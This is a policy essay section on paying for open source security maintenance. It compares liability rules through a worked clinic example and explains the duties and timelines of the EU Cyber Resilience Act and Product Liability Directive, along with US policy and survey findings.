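Some maintainers can't put in more hours for any amount a sponsor is likely to offer. Allbery (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, points out that many who look after small projects already have jobs and have used up their spare time. Few sponsors offer enough money for long enough to make quitting those jobs sensible. Others don't maintain software for money. Allbery says they do it largely because they enjoy it, and that floods of security reports, even accurate ones, take the enjoyment away. He argues from experience and has no data on how common such people are, but 16% of respondents to Tidelift's survey were unpaid and didn't want pay, which fits what he says. The cURL team's month off, which cost sponsors nothing, also supports his argument,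 because the maintainers went back to neglected code and remembered why they liked the work.

If a maintainer has a full-time job and gives her project five hours a week, a $10,000 grant at $100 an hour would pay for about two more hours a week for a year, which she may not have. A secure salary of $200,000 could raise her total from five hours to 40, but GitHub would need $1.38 million to give $10,000 each to 138 projects, and that would pay only about seven such salaries. Small grants suit freelancers and people who can reduce their hours at another job. For other maintainers, a funder has to choose between paying a few salaries and giving many grants that would hardly help.

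Jeremy Stanley, to whom Allbery was replying, wanted more people to take over routine upkeep, most of it unrelated to security, so that maintainers who know the code but can't work longer could spend their existing hours on vulnerability reports. A sponsor could pay for that help even if the maintainer refused money for herself, although she would still have to spend some of her time training the newcomer.

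## Liability rules and legal duties to maintain software

Sponsorships and pledges are voluntary, so a company can ship a component for twenty years and pay nothing towards its maintenance. The law can change this through a liability rule, which makes a company compensate the people its product harms, or through a regulatory duty, which requires the company to take certain steps before any harm occurs and lets an authority fine it if it doesn't. The European Union has recently adopted a law of each kind. The United States government proposed a liability rule in 2023 but has since moved away from the idea.

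### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. Current law often does not assign costs this way for software. Murphy and Stone point out that a breached company is rarely liable for its customers' costs, such as those from leaked card numbers, and so may rationally ignore them.

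If an attacker gets into the clinic through the photo component, the law could make the volunteers, the clinic or the supplier of the booking software bear the loss. The volunteers know the code best, but they earn nothing from the clinic, and most would probably stop publishing if they could be sued. The clinic can install updates but can't judge a thousand components. The supplier chose the component, can send a new version to every customer and can spread the cost among its customers through its prices. It can also pay the volunteers. The supplier can therefore usually prevent the loss at the lowest cost, even if other people do the repair.

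Once a patched version is available, the clinic can prevent the break-in with an hour's work, but it has less reason to do so if the supplier must pay for the damage anyway. A sensible rule would therefore reduce the clinic's compensation if it ignored the update.

The Atlantic Council wants the AI companies whose models produce the large number of reports to do more, including supporting maintainers directly. These companies may well be able to check reports more cheaply than anyone else, but they can't update the clinic's software.

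### Three rules compared

Under strict liability, the supplier pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. A safe harbour protects a supplier from liability if it followed a set list of practices.

Suppose the supplier has 1,000 clinics as customers, and a break-in through the photo component would cost them $2 million in total. The chance of a break-in is 10% a year if the supplier does nothing. Prompt patching costs $40,000 a year and lowers the chance to 5%. Paying for upstream work as well costs another $40,000 and lowers it to 2%. Documenting its security procedures costs the supplier $30,000 and lowers the chance only to 9%.

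| Rule | What the supplier does | Supplier's yearly cost | Clinics' expected uncompensated loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability | Patching and upstream work | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Negligence, if courts expect upstream work | Patching and upstream work | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Negligence, if courts expect only patching | Patching | $40,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
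| Safe harbour for documentation | Documentation | $30,000 | $180,000 | $210,000 |

Strict liability gives the best result even if the court doesn't know what good maintenance involves. Negligence does equally well only if the court knows to ask about upstream work. The effect of a safe harbour depends on which measures it requires. One that required patching and upstream work would do as well as strict liability, but the one in the table is worse than no liability because the supplier spends $30,000 to prevent $20,000 of losses.

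Strict liability works less well on companies that can't pay. If the supplier has only $500,000, it can't lose more than that, so doing nothing costs it an expected $50,000 a year. Patching would cost it $65,000 in total, and patching plus upstream work $90,000, so it does nothing. Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer charged careful suppliers less.

Liability also doesn't end free riding among suppliers. Suppose the upstream work costs $400,000, enough for two maintainers, and 20 such suppliers use the component. The work would save each of them $60,000 a year in expected compensation, or $1.2 million altogether, but no supplier will spend $400,000 to save $60,000, so all 20 do no more than patch. Liability does make an agreement much easier to reach, because seven suppliers could share the cost and come out ahead. Without liability, the savings would go to 20,000 clinics that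 are very unlikely to organise. This seems to be the strongest economic argument for liability as a way to fund maintenance.

AI also changes what counts as negligence. Under a formula that American courts took from a 1947 barge case, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. As AI makes it cheaper to search for flaws, failing to search becomes negligent in more cases. But most of the cost of a fix comes after the search, so a court that considered only the price of a scan would demand too much.

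### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates hardware and software products sold in the EU, including those from foreign companies. It entered into force in December 2024, but most of its duties start later. The table also includes the EU's new product liability rules.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products under the Act |
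| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive, for products put on the market after that date |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Act, including duties on components, support periods and open source stewards |

In July 2026, the European Commission confirmed the Cyber Resilience Act's September 2026 and December 2027 dates in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. It also drafted a two-month extension for the bodies writing the technical standards that manufacturers will use to show compliance, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The extension would leave manufacturers less time to work with the finished standards.

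The Act covers the clinic's booking software if the supplier sells it for installation on the clinic's own server. If the supplier runs it as an ordinary web service, the Act mostly doesn't apply, although another EU law regulates the security of medium-sized and large cloud providers. The Act therefore does not cover much of the software people use through a browser.

Manufacturers must exercise "due diligence" when they build in other people's components, including free ones from volunteers. They must not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also keep a machine-readable list of components, but the list only has to cover the top-level ones. For example, a supplier would have to list a photo component, but not necessarily the decompression component inside it.

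A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the maintainers and fix it in its own product, rather than wait for volunteers to do so. If it develops a fix, it must share the code with them. These duties are the part of the Act most likely to reduce the unpaid work of fixing flaws, but the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for the maintainers' review, and the maintainers don't have to accept the fix.

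The ban on known vulnerabilities may become harder to comply with as AI companies publish flaws sooner. If volunteers don't fix a serious flaw within Anthropic's new 30-day deadline, the flaw becomes public, and from December 2027 a manufacturer would probably have to fix or remove the affected component before putting a new product on sale.

**Support periods.** Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities, including those in components, for as long as they expect people to use the product. The minimum is five years unless the expected use is shorter. Manufacturers must state the end date when they sell the product and keep each security update available for at least ten years. A software maker may stop patching an old version if users can move to the newest one without paying for it or for changes to their systems.

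If the last maintainer of the photo component left in the second year, the support period would continue, and the supplier would have to maintain the code itself, pay somebody else to do so or replace it. The Act could therefore create demand for maintaining components that no sponsor has noticed. Where appropriate, products must also install security updates automatically by default, though users can opt out. Owners' delays in installing updates probably cause far more intrusions than a lack of funding for fixes does, so automatic updates could prevent more harm than the sharing duty.

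Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, so the Act will do little about end-of-life equipment already in use.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an attack using a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The duty also covers products sold before 11 September 2026. The manufacturer submits the reports through a single website to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and must also tell affected users.

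Reporting an exploited flaw before a patch exists creates a risk that its details will leak. The national team that receives a report can delay passing it on for security reasons, for instance while those involved coordinate disclosure. Attackers tried to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, five weeks after the reporting duty began. A manufacturer that learned of attacks on PHP inside its product would have had to report them within a day, but reporting could not have produced PHP's patch any sooner.

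Bressers (2026), in *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson*, summarises his guest's view of the reporting duty as "not too bad". The trade association DIGITALEUROPE complains in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that the different deadlines in EU laws make companies file premature updates instead of fixing incidents. It wants the deadlines to converge on 72 hours.

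**Open source stewards.** Volunteers who publish code without making money from it have no duties under the Act, but stewards have a few. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open source software intended for commercial use. They must have a written security policy and cooperate with authorities. To the extent that they take part in development, they must also report exploited vulnerabilities. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains that stewards' duties don't begin until 11 December 2027, although ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stewards beside manufacturers without giving them a separate starting date.

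**Penalties.** Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers that break the main rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €25 million. That would employ 125 maintainers for a year at €200,000 each, but the Act doesn't direct any of the money to maintainers. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline for reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, and open-source software stewards can't be fined at all.

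### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act punishes companies for breaking its rules even if no one is harmed. The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, lets injured people claim compensation. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product, and explicitly covers software as a product, whether supplied on a device, as a download or through the cloud.

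Liability is strict, so a claimant must show that a defect in the product caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act may also help a claimant win.

A manufacturer normally isn't liable if the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from a missing security update that was necessary for safety and within its control. The directive doesn't itself oblige manufacturers to publish updates, but they may have to pay for the resulting harm if they don't. A court can reduce the compensation if the victim carelessly failed to install an update.

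Open source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds such software into its product and the software makes the product defective, the company is liable and the volunteers are not. This closely follows Calabresi's principle.

Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence may become harder to use as AI models find flaws that people missed for years.

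The directive covers few of the losses that cyberattacks usually cause. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. Businesses can't claim for lost production, and a breach of privacy alone isn't grounds for a claim. If thieves copied the clinic's records, neither the clinic nor most of its patients would have a claim, but a patient whose insulin pump gave the wrong dose after an attack would. The directive therefore gives makers of medical devices and cars a strong reason to care about their components, but gives the supplier of the booking software only a weak one.

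### The United States

American software companies usually disclaim most liability in their licences, and courts have generally enforced those terms. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for a law that would hold companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and would stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Companies that followed secure development practices would get a safe harbour. The strategy said that responsibility should not fall on the open source developer of a component in a commercial product.

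Congress had passed no such law when Biden left office in January 2025, but his administration did require companies that sold software to federal agencies to state that they followed secure practices. In June 2025, an executive order by Trump dropped a plan to make suppliers submit evidence for their statements, and in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for. Regulators can still act after a breach, as they did against Equifax, but that puts pressure on the company that lost the data, not on its software suppliers.

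Anderson's cash-machine example supports a liability rule, since the banks that bore the burden of proof suffered less fraud. But unlike a bank, which controls its cash machines, a software company doesn't control whether a customer installs a patch or leaves a password in a public file. A court would therefore have to work out how much of the loss was the company's fault.

Opponents also argue that every large program has flaws, so strict liability could ruin careful companies after a single bad attack. A negligence rule avoids this but requires a standard of care, and good software practice changes within months while lawsuits can take years. Large companies can afford lawyers and insurance more easily than small ones, so liability might leave buyers with fewer suppliers. These objections are serious against unlimited liability but weaker against a narrow rule, such as liability for selling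 a product with a serious flaw that the supplier had known about for months, because a supplier can avoid that liability at a reasonable cost.

American companies that sell in Europe have to obey the EU's rules anyway, though many don't know it. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 843 people, mostly in the software industry, in which 72% of respondents in the United States and Canada knew little or nothing about the Cyber Resilience Act.

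### How manufacturers have responded so far

A company facing these duties could pay for upstream work, but it could also drop the component, keep a private copy with its own fixes (a "fork"), or produce documents that satisfy an inspector. Lawson's survey, which included about 200 manufacturers, is the best early evidence of which option companies will choose. However, its publisher, the Linux Foundation, would benefit from more upstream funding. The foundation also recruited respondents partly from its own subscribers, who are probably better informed about open source than most manufacturers.

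In January 2026, 51% of the manufacturers passively relied on upstream projects for security fixes, and another 23% patched components internally. Only 34% regularly assessed the security of their open source components. None of these figures had changed significantly since January 2025. Twenty percent had decided not to contribute security fixes in future. Lawson gives the undecided share as both 39% and 59%, apparently because the larger figure includes the 20% who had decided against contributing. If so, at most 41% were contributing fixes or planning to.

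These answers show that a known deadline almost two years away had changed little. They are not evidence that the Act has failed, because none of its duties on manufacturers applied yet. From December 2027, manufacturers that refuse to contribute will find it hard to comply if they write their own fixes, because the Act will require them to share those fixes.

Sharing a fix may take a company almost no effort while creating work for maintainers. Suppose 50 suppliers find the same flaw in the photo component and each sends its own patch. If each patch takes an hour to read, a volunteer with five hours a week will spend ten weeks on one flaw. OpenSSF also expects manufacturers that trace an attack to a component to ask its maintainers for information and help. Stenberg received a similar request in January 2022, when a large company gave him 24 hours to answer questions about Log4j, which he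 doesn't maintain and cURL doesn't use.

Private copies are the most expensive way to avoid working with upstream projects. A separate 2025 survey for the Linux Foundation found that the average organisation spent 5,160 hours, or $258,000, maintaining private copies for each product release. Lawson breaks this down into 86 copies at 60 hours each. At four releases a year, one copy would cost $12,000, so 17 companies that each kept a private copy of the same component would together spend more than a maintainer's salary of $200,000.

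The Linux Foundation concludes that the Act will push companies to contribute upstream. The foundation's *The CRA Readiness Reality* adds that the Act's requirements on tracing the origin of code make private copies hard to sustain. This push is plausible for large companies, which keep 136 private copies on average, but less so for companies with fewer than 250 employees, which keep seven and spend only about $7,350 per release on them. Companies already pay to maintain private copies without the Act, which suggests that they either don't notice the cost or have other reasons for keeping them, such as features that the upstream project doesn't want.

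There seem to be no published figures on how many components companies have dropped because of the Act. Dropping a component can improve security if the product didn't need it. But a company that replaces a well-tested component with its own hurried version may add flaws that nobody outside the company can look for. Small components maintained by one volunteer are probably the most likely to be dropped, because a cautious lawyer will prefer a component backed by a foundation.

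Documentation is the cheapest way for manufacturers to respond to the Act, which requires a lot of it. Only 32% of the manufacturers in Lawson's study produced component lists for all their products, so many will have to start by making these lists. A list helps a company find a vulnerable component quickly, as the struggle to locate Log4j showed, but it doesn't fix the component. How much the Act achieves beyond paperwork will depend on whether inspectors ask what a company did about a neglected component after listing it.

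Lawson also argues that investing in upstream projects directly improves security, because projects with more contributing organisations had better security scores. Across 12,863 projects, the correlation was 0.57 on one measure and 0.40 on another. But companies may prefer projects that are already well run, and Champion and Hill's Debian data showed no clear benefit from having more contributors.

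### Effects on maintainers

The Act burdens volunteers much less than many of them realise. Of the 109 non-commercial developers Lawson surveyed, 61% were unsure whether it affected them and 13% believed it applied to their contributions. Only 58% said they would continue contributing as usual. The Commission's July 2026 guidance, which contains 67 practical examples, may since have reassured some of them.

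Some maintainers who earn money from their software have reason to be careful. Donations don't make a project commercial if the maintainer isn't seeking a profit, and neither does financial support from manufacturers on its own. But charging more for technical support than it costs to provide can count as commercial activity, and could make a maintainer a manufacturer with the full set of duties. Support contracts have paid for full-time work on cURL when sponsorships were too small. If maintainers avoid such contracts out of caution, the Act could cut off one of the few dependable sources of money for upstream work.

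The Act gives stewards new tasks but no money to carry them out. Half of the 28 stewards in Lawson's survey named financial support among their greatest needs, and 39% named legal guidance, though the sample is small and the figures are only a rough indication.

The Act may also be increasing the number of flaws that need fixing. Lawson counts 394% more published vulnerabilities across about 14,000 open source projects in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and suggests that companies checking their components before the deadlines contributed to the rise. AI scanning is probably a much bigger cause. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database grew by only about a third in the same period, so wider coverage of projects also seems to have inflated Lawson's count.

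ENISA must produce its first report on trends in the manufacturers' notifications by September 2028, and the Commission must evaluate the whole Act by December 2030. The Act doesn't require either body to measure how much money or how many fixes upstream projects receive. To learn whether the sharing duty works, researchers would need to start counting manufacturers' contributions before the duty begins in December 2027.
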